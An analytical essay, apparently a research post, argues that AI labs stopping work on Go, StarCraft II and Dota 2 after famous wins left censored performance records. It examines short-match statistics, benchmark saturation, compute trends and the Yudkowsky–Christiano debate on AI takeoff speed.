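The most obvious loss is the record of how much programs improve after the win. Grace's table for Go gives the time programs had spent above superhuman level as ">3" years, because that period hadn't ended in 2020. But the summary on the same page gives it as "3 years", so anyone who copies that figure reports a minimum as an exact value. The unrecorded improvement can be large. In chess, where testing continued, the top rating rose by about 650 points in the 14 years after programs passed the best human.

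People also tend to date superhuman play from the headline win. Grace dates superhuman Go to 2017, the year of the Ke Jie match, but notes that the win didn't show AlphaGo was better overall. Such a date can be too late, because labs choose when to hold a match and a careful lab may wait until its program is well ahead. AlphaGo Master had already beaten professionals 60–0 online before it met Ke Jie, so the true date for Go could be somewhat earlier. The date of a win can also be too early. Deep Blue's win came nine years before AI Impacts' date for superhuman chess, and the usual date for StarCraft II, 2018, is too early if superhuman means beating the best players on fair terms.

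When a lab stops after a win, any restrictions still in place also stay in the record. OpenAI had been lifting restrictions on Dota 2 for ten months, and readers in 2018 could reasonably expect it to lift the rest. It stopped while the game was still limited to 17 heroes, and people now cite its results simply as results in Dota 2. The hero limit is easy to leave out of such citations, which can get even basic details wrong. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* cites the win over OG as evidence of "superhuman capabilities" but places it at The International 2018, where OpenAI Five lost both its games.

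People then treat a program's average strength as its worst-case strength, because a few matches can only measure the average. Even the people who ran the tests can blur the difference. Berner and colleagues write in their summary that OpenAI Five defeated "99.4% of human players" in its public event, but 99.4% was its share of games won. Of the 3,193 teams, 29 beat it at least once, so 99.1% never did. The two percentages are close, but neither shows how the program did against the team that had worked out how to beat it.

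According to Canaan and colleagues, the AI researcher Mike Cook had already warned that OpenAI Five's skill at one part of the game, such as team fights, could make it look more competent overall than it was, and that it might fail in situations it had never met in self-play. The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row avoided big fights. Finding such a weakness takes time and many games, which a project that ends at its headline result doesn't provide.

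Finally, progress usually looks slow after a lab leaves a game, but this doesn't show that the game had become hard to improve at, because effort falls at the same time. OpenAI credited its win over OG mainly to extra training compute. Nobody has since used nearly as much on Dota 2, and most later StarCraft II projects had far less computing power than AlphaStar. A famous result can also discourage more work. Liu and Garrison describe a "chilling effect" in medicine, where years may pass before anyone repeats a trial that stopped early.

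Lower effort can't explain everything. Later developers also had better methods, so they got more strength from the same computing power, as Wu's work on KataGo showed. Rating points probably get harder to gain as programs improve. Separating these causes would require a record of each group's spending and ratings, and few groups have published one.

### One exit, two opposite errors

To see how these effects combine, suppose the best human at some game has a rating of 3,700. A lab raises the best program's rating from 3,000 to 4,200 in two years, wins a famous match and stops working on the game. Hobbyists and academics then add 100 points a year, so eight years later the best program is rated 5,000.

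Someone who has only the lab's part of the record could estimate the level in year 10 in two ways:

| Method | Estimate for year 10 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the lab's 600 points a year | 9,000 | 4,000 too high |
| Treat the lab's last rating as the ceiling | 4,200 | 800 too low |

Both estimates start from correct figures, but the lab's rate of improvement comes from a period of unusual effort and may not last, and its final rating is only a minimum. Even the smaller error matters, because 800 points multiply the odds by 100 under the Elo formula. A program rated 4,200 would have odds of about 18 to 1 against the best human, and one rated 5,000 about 1,800 to 1.

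A historian who relied on the match would also date the start of superhuman play ten months too late. At 600 points a year, the program passes the best human after 14 months, but the match takes place after 24.

Adding the later ratings corrects the level, but it doesn't explain why progress slowed from 600 points a year to 100. The newcomers may have put in a sixth of the lab's effort and gained just as many points per unit of effort, which would mean the game had not become any harder. But the ratings would be the same if they had put in as much effort as the lab and each point had taken six times as much work.

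### How little a short match proves

*Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) argues that famous matches between people and programs produce "very limited interpretable results", partly because the matches are short.

Suppose a program has the same chance, p, of winning each game, and no game affects another. Its chance of winning n games in a row is pⁿ. A common statistical convention is to reject a value of p if it would produce a result at least this good less than 5% of the time. For a perfect score, the lowest value that survives is therefore

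p = 0.05^(1/n)

The Elo column converts each value into the program's rating lead, which is negative if the program is the weaker player.

| Score | Where it occurred | Lowest win probability not rejected | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | OpenAI Five against OG | 0.22 | −216 |
| 3–0 | AlphaGo against Ke Jie | 0.37 | −94 |
| 8–0 | OpenAI Five's four announced 2–0 wins over professional teams | 0.69 | +137 |
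| 60–0 | AlphaGo Master against professionals online | 0.95 | +516 |

A 2–0 win is therefore compatible with a program that would lose almost four games in five. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol is slightly weaker evidence than a 3–0 win, since it is compatible with a win rate as low as 0.34. A best-of-three match is too short to rule out an even contest, because the shortest perfect score that does so is 5–0, which an equal player would achieve about 3% of the time.

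These are the lowest values consistent with the scores, not best guesses. OpenAI had other evidence that its program was stronger than OG, including the private wins and the huge improvement over the version that had lost in August. The 8–0 and 60–0 scores also combine games against different opponents, so they describe an average chance of winning, and one opponent could have been much harder to beat than the rest.

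Longer series were possible even in the early 1990s. Canaan and colleagues report that TD-Gammon, an IBM backgammon program, lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. That result is much stronger evidence that the two were close than a 2–0 score would be that one side was superior.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. A player with an even chance in each match who tries up to three times, and stops at the first win, will end with a win

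1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

of the time. Even a player who wins only 30% of matches will manage it 66% of the time. If later accounts mention only the last match, they will make both players look like champions.

This calculation assumes that the player doesn't improve between attempts. The programs did improve, so the calculation exaggerates how much luck could have helped the labs. Their losses were also public, as OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the win over OG, so anyone who counts all the matches can correct for the repeated attempts, at least roughly.

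The assumption that games are independent is harder to fix, because people learn, as N0tail expected OG to do over fifty games. A short match would miss this. If a team's chance of winning started at 5% and rose by five percentage points with each game, the program would win all of the first three games 73% of the time. But the two sides would be even by the tenth game, and the team would have a 75% chance of winning the fifteenth.

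The results of OpenAI's public event confirm that games against the program are not independent in practice. One team won ten in a row. If people had had the same 0.6% chance of winning each of the 7,257 games, the probability of such a streak anywhere among them would have been less than one in a billion billion. Some teams were much better than average, which explains part of this. But a team needs about a 93% chance of winning each game to have even a 50% chance of winning ten straight, and no professional team had come near that against the final version of the program.

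For the same reason, a very large number of games doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Before the event, Irpan thought AlphaGo Master's 60 games were few compared with the number of people who would try to beat OpenAI Five, and that the number of people trying would matter more than their skill. When one team did find a plan that reliably beat the program, the program's average result hardly changed.

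### How an exit differs from a test that runs out

Many tests of AI models also stop being useful, but usually because the best models already score about as high as they can. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest that seems achievable. The paper found that 29 of 60 tests for language models showed signs of saturation. If the best scores are close together but well below that limit, the test has only stagnated, and a better model may later score clearly higher. Computer chess looked much like a stagnated test between 2008 and 2013.

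Tier 4 of FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a recent case. It consists of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and solved the only problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, two of the 43 problems are public and the scores cover the other 41. A score of 97.6% is therefore 40 correct answers, so later models can improve on it by only one.

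This record is censored too, since a nearly perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test. A good result also ended it. But the test's maximum score was known from the start, so nobody should mistake it for a limit on AI. The earlier, lower scores of several companies' models are on record, and the models remain available for other tests, an option outsiders never had with AlphaGo. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on an index that combines many tests, two points ahead of its nearest rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

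Epoch AI had a harder test ready before Tier 4 became too easy. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and must produce a proof or disproof that a computer can verify. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Together, scores of 97.6% on one test and 3% on the next show much more clearly what the model can do than either score alone.

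The rules also guard against stopping at the first success. Epoch AI made many further attempts with GPT-6 Astra on larger budgets, and the model eventually solved five of the 68 problems at least once. It solved two of those in only one of three attempts. Epoch AI published these results separately and left the official score at 3%. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, argue that AI's recent solutions to open problems don't amount to a systematic study of what it can do. Testing a fixed list of problems on a fixed budget also records the failures, which announcements of solutions leave out.

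These tests also have defects. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of Tier 4's original 50 problems and removed seven. Before that, a model could have been marked wrong for a correct answer, and a plateau in scores could have reflected errors in the test. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so the test is less independent of the labs than the chess rating lists were.

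Games against people also stop showing whether a program is improving once it wins all of them. AlphaGo was close to that point in 2017, which makes DeepMind's decision to retire it from such matches easier to understand. But programs can play each other, and AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, a difference in strength that games against people might never have shown. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, some people could still beat the programs, so games against people could still have measured improvement.

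## How do arguments about takeoff speed use these game records, and do the exits change them?

The speed of a takeoff affects how people should prepare for it. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the best-known debate on the subject, people who expect a slower takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right in advance and work more on being able to steer governments and companies once AI arrives.

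Game results can't show how fast general AI will improve, but both sides of the debate over takeoff speed have used them as evidence. Because the labs stopped, there is little data from just after programs reached human level, the period that most resembles a takeoff.

### The crossing times

AI Impacts divides the history of a skill into three periods: from the first attempt to beginner level, from beginner to superhuman level, and the time since. For Go, Grace dates the first program to 1968, beginner level to before 1987, and superhuman level to 2017. The date for beginner level is uncertain because early programs didn't enter tournaments. It relies on informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading Go programs, and from a Go wiki.

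The StarCraft entry contradicts itself. Korzekwa (2020) writes in the summary of *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to "high professional" level. The table on the same page labels those 21 years "beginner to superhuman" and counts time above superhuman level from 2018. The evidence for 2018 is AlphaStar's 5–0 win over MaNa, who had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. Korzekwa warns that the win doesn't make AlphaStar the stronger player in general.

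The page appeared almost a year after DeepMind reported that about 60 people on the European server still ranked above AlphaStar's best race, but it doesn't use that result. The wiki version, Korzekwa (2020), last updated in March 2021, has the same table. Adding the ladder result changes it as follows:

| Period | AI Impacts | With the 2019 ladder result |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt to beginner | 1998, about 0 years | 1998, about 0 years |
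| Beginner to high professional | No separate entry | 1998–2018, about 21 years |
| High professional to superhuman | No separate entry | 2018 to an unknown date |
| Above superhuman | 2018 onwards, more than 2 years | No confirmed start |

The unknown date depends on what one accepts as proof. It would be late 2019 if AlphaStar's informal games against Serral are enough, or 2023 if one accepts Tencent's description of ROA-Star as superhuman, which would make the crossing about 25 years. If a program must beat the best players after they have had time to study it, none has done so yet, more than 28 years after the start. The table also combines two games, since 1998 is the year of the original StarCraft and AlphaStar played its 2010 sequel.

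"Superhuman" means something different in each of these histories. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* applies AI Impacts' template to limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, and ends the crossing in 2015, when the program Cepheus became effectively unbeatable. An earlier program, Polaris, which dates from 2007, was the first to beat a group of professionals by a statistically convincing margin. Ending the crossing with Polaris instead would shorten it from 18 years to about ten.

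| Game | Event that ends the crossing | Length |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | Beating a strong professional, 2018 | About 21 years |
| Go | Beating the world number one, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Chess | Passing the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Limit hold'em | Becoming effectively unbeatable, 2015 | 18 years, from above-average play |

The long time AI took to cross the range of human skill in these games seems to favour a slow takeoff, and correcting the StarCraft entry makes it look even longer. But for most of those decades only a handful of programmers worked on each game, so we can learn little from the totals about what a well-funded project can do.

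The top of the human range is more informative. AlphaGo took 19 months to go from beating Fan Hui, a European professional, to beating Ke Jie. StarCraft II has no matching figure, because DeepMind stopped after AlphaStar had beaten professionals but before it could reliably beat the best players. If that had taken another year, StarCraft would look like Go, but if it had taken another five, StarCraft would be one of the best examples of slow progress through the top of the human range.

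### Forecasts that nobody tested

In 2016 AI Impacts asked AI researchers about a stricter StarCraft II test. The program would see only a video of the screen, as a person does, and would have to beat the top players at least half the time. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2021, according to Korzekwa.

In early 2019, just after DeepMind announced AlphaStar's first wins, Korzekwa asked friends, colleagues and members of an online group about a harder version, in which the program would also need human speed and reaction times and would have to be "very clearly better than the best humans". The median of the 20 usable answers was two years, and the mean weighted by expertise was a little under four.

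Neither program seems to have appeared by December 2026. AlphaStar received lists of units instead of a picture, and no later program seems to have beaten the best players from video alone.

The missing result is weak evidence about how hard the task is, or about whether progress was slower than experts expected, because no leading lab seems to have made a serious attempt. DeepMind stopped work on AlphaStar in the year of Korzekwa's survey. People with more knowledge of machine learning had told Korzekwa that playing from the screen was within reach. The miss also doesn't show that the forecast was bad, since a 50% forecast should fail half the time.

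A looser forecast did come true. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, listed a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar beat TLO on 12 December that year, although DeepMind kept the match secret until January. The forecast as listed set no conditions on speed, camera or race, so the win counted even though TLO was not playing his main race.

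### A compute trend that ended at a Go program

AlphaGo Zero was also the last point on a widely quoted graph in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero had used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that was the graph's first point. At the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, the increase would have been sevenfold.

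The doubling time depends heavily on that last point. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an update of the analysis, puts AlexNet at about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, which implies roughly 1,700 for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI expects its figures to be right only to within a factor of two or three. Among the calculations it shows, the largest run apart from DeepMind's Go programs is Google's 2016 translation system, at 79 petaflop/s-days. Without the Go programs, a line from AlexNet to late 2017 would have shown 13.7 doublings in about 61 months, or one every four and a half months.

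Game programs soon fell behind the trend in training compute. When OpenAI Five beat OG, 18 months after AlphaGo Zero's publication, it had used about 800 petaflop/s-days to update its network. If the compute used in the largest training run had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have reached about 67,000 petaflop/s-days by then.

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI* argues that the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months until 2020, because OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used thousands of petaflop/s-days. That can't be right, since AlphaGo Zero had used nearly as much two and a half years earlier. At that rate, the largest run would have passed 900,000 petaflop/s-days by the time GPT-3 came out. The doubling time was between four and five months from AlexNet to GPT-3, but at least a year from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3. Later trend lines for the largest training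 runs also fit much better without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which are well above the line.

Some forecasts of when AI might match people used the trend. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" and asked how long it could continue. *On AI and Compute* discusses one of Carey's milestones, a project with enough computation to run a human brain for 18 years. With that much computation, a system might match an 18-year-old if its algorithms worked as well as a brain does.

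The doubling time of 3.4 months was too short because it came from drawing a general trend through an exceptional Go project. Correcting it to five months pushes such milestones back, but not very far. A thousandfold increase takes just over four years instead of just under three. The exits did little lasting damage to this record, because anyone with enough information can estimate the computation used to train the next large model, whatever it was built to do.

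### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about "foom", a very fast rise in an AI's abilities as it improves itself. Hanson doubted that a better basic design would matter much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took DeepMind's new program as evidence against this view. The argument has five steps:

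1. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and became stronger than the versions that had used it.
2. One lab built it from simple parts, without a market of companies supplying specialised components.
3. In two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond all of them.
4. No program redesigned itself along the way, so even without self-improvement, progress can look like foom.
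5. General AI could therefore also improve very quickly, and without much help from accumulated human knowledge.

DeepMind's results support the claim about human knowledge in Go, but Wu's Go-specific changes to KataGo show that this knowledge still speeds up training.

StarCraft II is a bigger problem for this step. In DeepMind's short trial runs, agents trained without human data did far worse than those trained with it, and DeepMind stopped working on the game before finding out whether a longer run or a better method could succeed without human games. A successful "AlphaStar Zero", trained without them, would have strengthened Yudkowsky's case considerably, and repeated failures would have strengthened Hanson's.

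A single lab's lead looks less durable now than it did in 2017. Facebook and volunteers copied DeepMind's method, and by the end of 2020 KataGo had probably matched or passed AlphaGo Zero. But these developers worked from DeepMind's papers. A lab that kept its method secret might hold its lead for longer, so the later record only partly weakens this step of the argument.

In discussing takeoff speed, Yudkowsky describes the programs of 2017 as "so strongly superhuman they're not really bothering any more". He treats DeepMind's exit as a sign of how strong its program was. That conclusion was sound for Go, but the same reasoning would be wrong for StarCraft II, where DeepMind stopped while dozens of people were still better than its program.

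Yudkowsky (2016) had been more cautious during AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, he thought it might take several years to see what truly superhuman play against a top professional looked like. AlphaGo retired the following year, so the best evidence came much later, from the ring attack and Shin Jin-seo's handicap match with KataGo.

More data on Go would not affect the last two steps much. The programs clearly didn't redesign themselves, and whether the lesson carries over to general AI depends on how Go differs from the rest of the world. The main difference is that a Go program can generate unlimited practice games with certain results. Yudkowsky acknowledges this but replies that people needed centuries to learn Go under the same rules. If his opponents believe that some facts about the real world are slow to learn however fast an AI thinks, he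 wants them to state that as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

In *How Different AGI Software*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, Hanson accepts that a single innovation can sometimes make a large difference to one product. But he argues that such large gains are rare and that most value comes from many small ones, usually found through detailed practice. The work on Go contains both kinds: two large improvements to AlphaGo's neural network, and many smaller ones that reduced the computation needed to train KataGo. Someone who stopped following Go research when DeepMind left would have seen mainly the large improvements.

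### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a slower takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate about the essay, Yudkowsky offers AlphaGo as a counterexample. He argues that its parts had precursors and little in it was new compared with existing AI, yet its playing strength broke the trend in Go.

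Christiano replies that Go was a small field that suddenly received a lot of investment:

1. Few people had worked on Go programs, so large improvements were still fairly easy to find.
2. DeepMind spent far more than anyone before it, and playing strength rose roughly as one would expect from that spending.
3. AI that speeds up AI research will come from an industry that already spends enormous sums, so nobody will be able to produce a similar jump just by starting to try.

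The history before DeepMind's exit is enough to support the first step. In an essay written between AlphaGo's matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, Brundage put AlphaGo's team at 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two on Go at Facebook.

The second step needs much better data. Christiano says the crucial input is exactly how strength depends on research spending, and admits he doesn't know in detail what happened in Go. DeepMind never published a yearly budget for AlphaGo. DeepMind's exit could be a rough test. Spending on Go fell afterward, so progress should have slowed if spending had been driving it.

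In a follow-up discussion a week later between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated how far AlphaGo Zero was ahead of the earlier trend. (He calls the program AlphaZero, but he takes its rating from the AlphaGo Zero paper.) Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress, made in 5 years, or 11 years ahead of schedule

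He subtracted at least two years because the program ran on better hardware, and a little more because self-play exaggerates rating gaps. That left seven to nine years, but his best guess was "probably 10", up from the five or six he had given two and a half hours earlier.

Results from later Go programs extend this calculation, though only very roughly. If Leela Zero's last networks stand in for AlphaGo Zero, KataGo was 470 to 670 points ahead of it by the end of 2020. Allowing for slower networks, KataGo gained perhaps another 430 to 630 points in its public run. The total is 900 to 1,300 points in the nine years since AlphaGo Zero, or 100 to 145 a year.

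| Period | Elo points a year |
|---|---|
| Before AlphaGo (Christiano's estimate) | About 200 |
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, 2015–2017 | About 1,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero to KataGo, 2017–2026 | 100 to 145 |

At these rates, the lead over the old trend has shrunk from 11 years to between 6.5 and 8.5, without correcting for hardware. Go programs could still get much stronger after AlphaGo Zero, but they improved more slowly once DeepMind left. The calculation combines ratings from separate pools, and it would overstate the gain if AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than Leela Zero.

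Christiano's explanation predicts the slowdown after 2017, but lower spending probably can't account for all of it. KataGo's cluster and volunteers almost certainly used far more computing power than Go programmers had before 2015, yet the programs gained rating points more slowly than they had then, probably because points had become harder to earn. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a slowdown so far above human level doesn't make the passage through human level any more gradual.

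Gains in training efficiency raise a difficulty for Christiano's third step. He cites image recognition as an example of steady progress, and OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months since 2012. At that rate, a ninefold reduction takes more than four years, but Wu achieved one in a single project on Go. This fits Christiano's view that neglected problems yield faster progress. However, DeepMind had just spent heavily on the same problem, and one person still found a ninefold reduction. A large, well-funded industry might therefore miss similar gains, although DeepMind was probably not trying very hard to reduce the computation it used for training.

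The game records can't show whether the AI industry will already be spending so much before a takeoff that no project can jump ahead, because that depends on economics.

Chess is a fairer test of the two men's expectations, because people kept measuring the strength of chess programs. Yudkowsky guessed that a graph of chess strength would rise a little faster around Deep Blue, level off, and then jump with DeepMind's programs. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress, and only one equal to four years, in 2008. The SSDF's top rating also didn't jump when Stockfish began using a neural network. Draws may hide part of the improvement, but the evidence on this point favours Christiano.

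### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend depends on which trend it is compared with. Brundage argued that a comparison with earlier programs should allow for AlphaGo's hardware, data and team. The largest version used 280 graphics chips and 1,920 ordinary processors. Changing the hardware alone raised the program's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly from amateur to professional level. AlphaGo's success was also less surprising than newspapers suggested, since in 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the existing trend and predicted that programs would pass people in four years.

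Brundage extrapolated the relationship between hardware and strength to the thinking time planned for the Lee Sedol match, and estimated a rating of around 3,500. DeepMind later rated the version of AlphaGo that played Lee at 3,739. More hardware could explain a good part of that improvement, but not all of it.

Later Go programs weaken the argument that playing strength came from the hardware used during games. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were much stronger than the version that beat Lee but ran on far fewer chips, and KataGo seems to need only a short search to outplay people. But AlphaGo Zero's training used more computation than any other run on OpenAI's original graph, except perhaps AlphaZero's, so the later data point to training hardware and better methods as the explanation.

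AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, happened at once. Jumps of 10 to 100 years count as "moderate" discontinuities, and jumps of 100 years or more count as "large" ones. Christiano's estimates for AlphaGo Zero, from 7 to 11 years ahead of schedule, fall on both sides of the threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

The phrase "on one occasion" turns out to matter even more. Dividing each rise in DeepMind's ratings by Christiano's 200 points a year gives:

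| Step | Reached by | Elo gain | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best program of 2012 to AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | About 1,160 | 5.8 |
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 595 | 3.0 |
| AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | 1,119 | 5.6 |
| AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 327 | 1.6 |

No single step reaches ten years, but together they total 16. If DeepMind had worked in secret and announced only AlphaGo Zero, the same research would have produced a moderate discontinuity. Whether AlphaGo counts as a discontinuity therefore depends partly on how often DeepMind published.

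Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks what the graph of progress looked like inside DeepMind, including how many designs the team tried and how good the second-best one was. Many discarded attempts would probably make the rise look smoother. DeepMind has published only part of the answer. Two network changes each added about 600 points, equal to three years of earlier progress, so some steps inside the lab were also large.

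None of these figures is adjusted for hardware. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts' own list of projects, which describes Go strength "adjusted for hardware" as a particularly important case to check. Checking it would require running old and new programs on the same machines, as the SSDF did in chess. Testers could do this with KataGo and the programs that came before AlphaGo, but not with any version of AlphaGo, so the steps in the table, which matter most, would still be missing.

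Even if progress in Go did jump, that would also be limited evidence about general AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that large jumps are rare across technologies, then examines whether general AI has features that make one more likely. Go would add one case to the count of jumps, but it couldn't show whether general AI is a typical technology or an exception.

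### What a complete record would leave open

Even if no ratings were missing, people could still disagree about how to measure the jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its growth rate never changes, but its IQ rises from 73 after six years to 219 after seven. Anyone who judged it by whether it could do a person's job would see almost no progress for six years and then a sudden change.

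Go is a real example of this problem. Christiano first described AlphaGo's lead in "stones", and Yudkowsky worried that someone had searched for a measure that made the jump look predictable. Christiano explained that by "stone" he meant a fixed 230 Elo points, the value of one handicap stone among amateurs. On that conversion, the gap of about 1,240 points between KataGo and the highest-rated human is more than five stones, but the 2026 match suggested about two. KataGo looks modestly better than the best human in handicap stones but almost unbeatable in even games. Both measures are valid, but they don't show which kind of gap would matter for an AI that does research or runs a company.

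*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* assumes that AI's abilities rise continuously with more training computation and better algorithms, and asks whether nearly human-level AI will arrive many years before human-level AI. Go programs have kept improving with both, which is broadly compatible with that assumption. But in such a model, the speed of takeoff depends on how much AI adds to AI research, which Go ratings don't measure.

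Yudkowsky and Christiano are also closer on Go than they seem in their argument. Ajeya Cotra, who joined their second discussion, recalled Yudkowsky allowing that AI could go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours if this happened in the middle of rapid self-improvement, or in a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. She pointed out that Christiano basically expects it to take a couple of years.

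The two men agreed that an AI able to take off in two years would come before one able to do so in two hours. They disagreed about whether the slower one would come more than two years earlier, leaving the world time to react. AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five all improved because people kept redesigning them, so the game records would not have settled that question even if the labs had kept working on the games.
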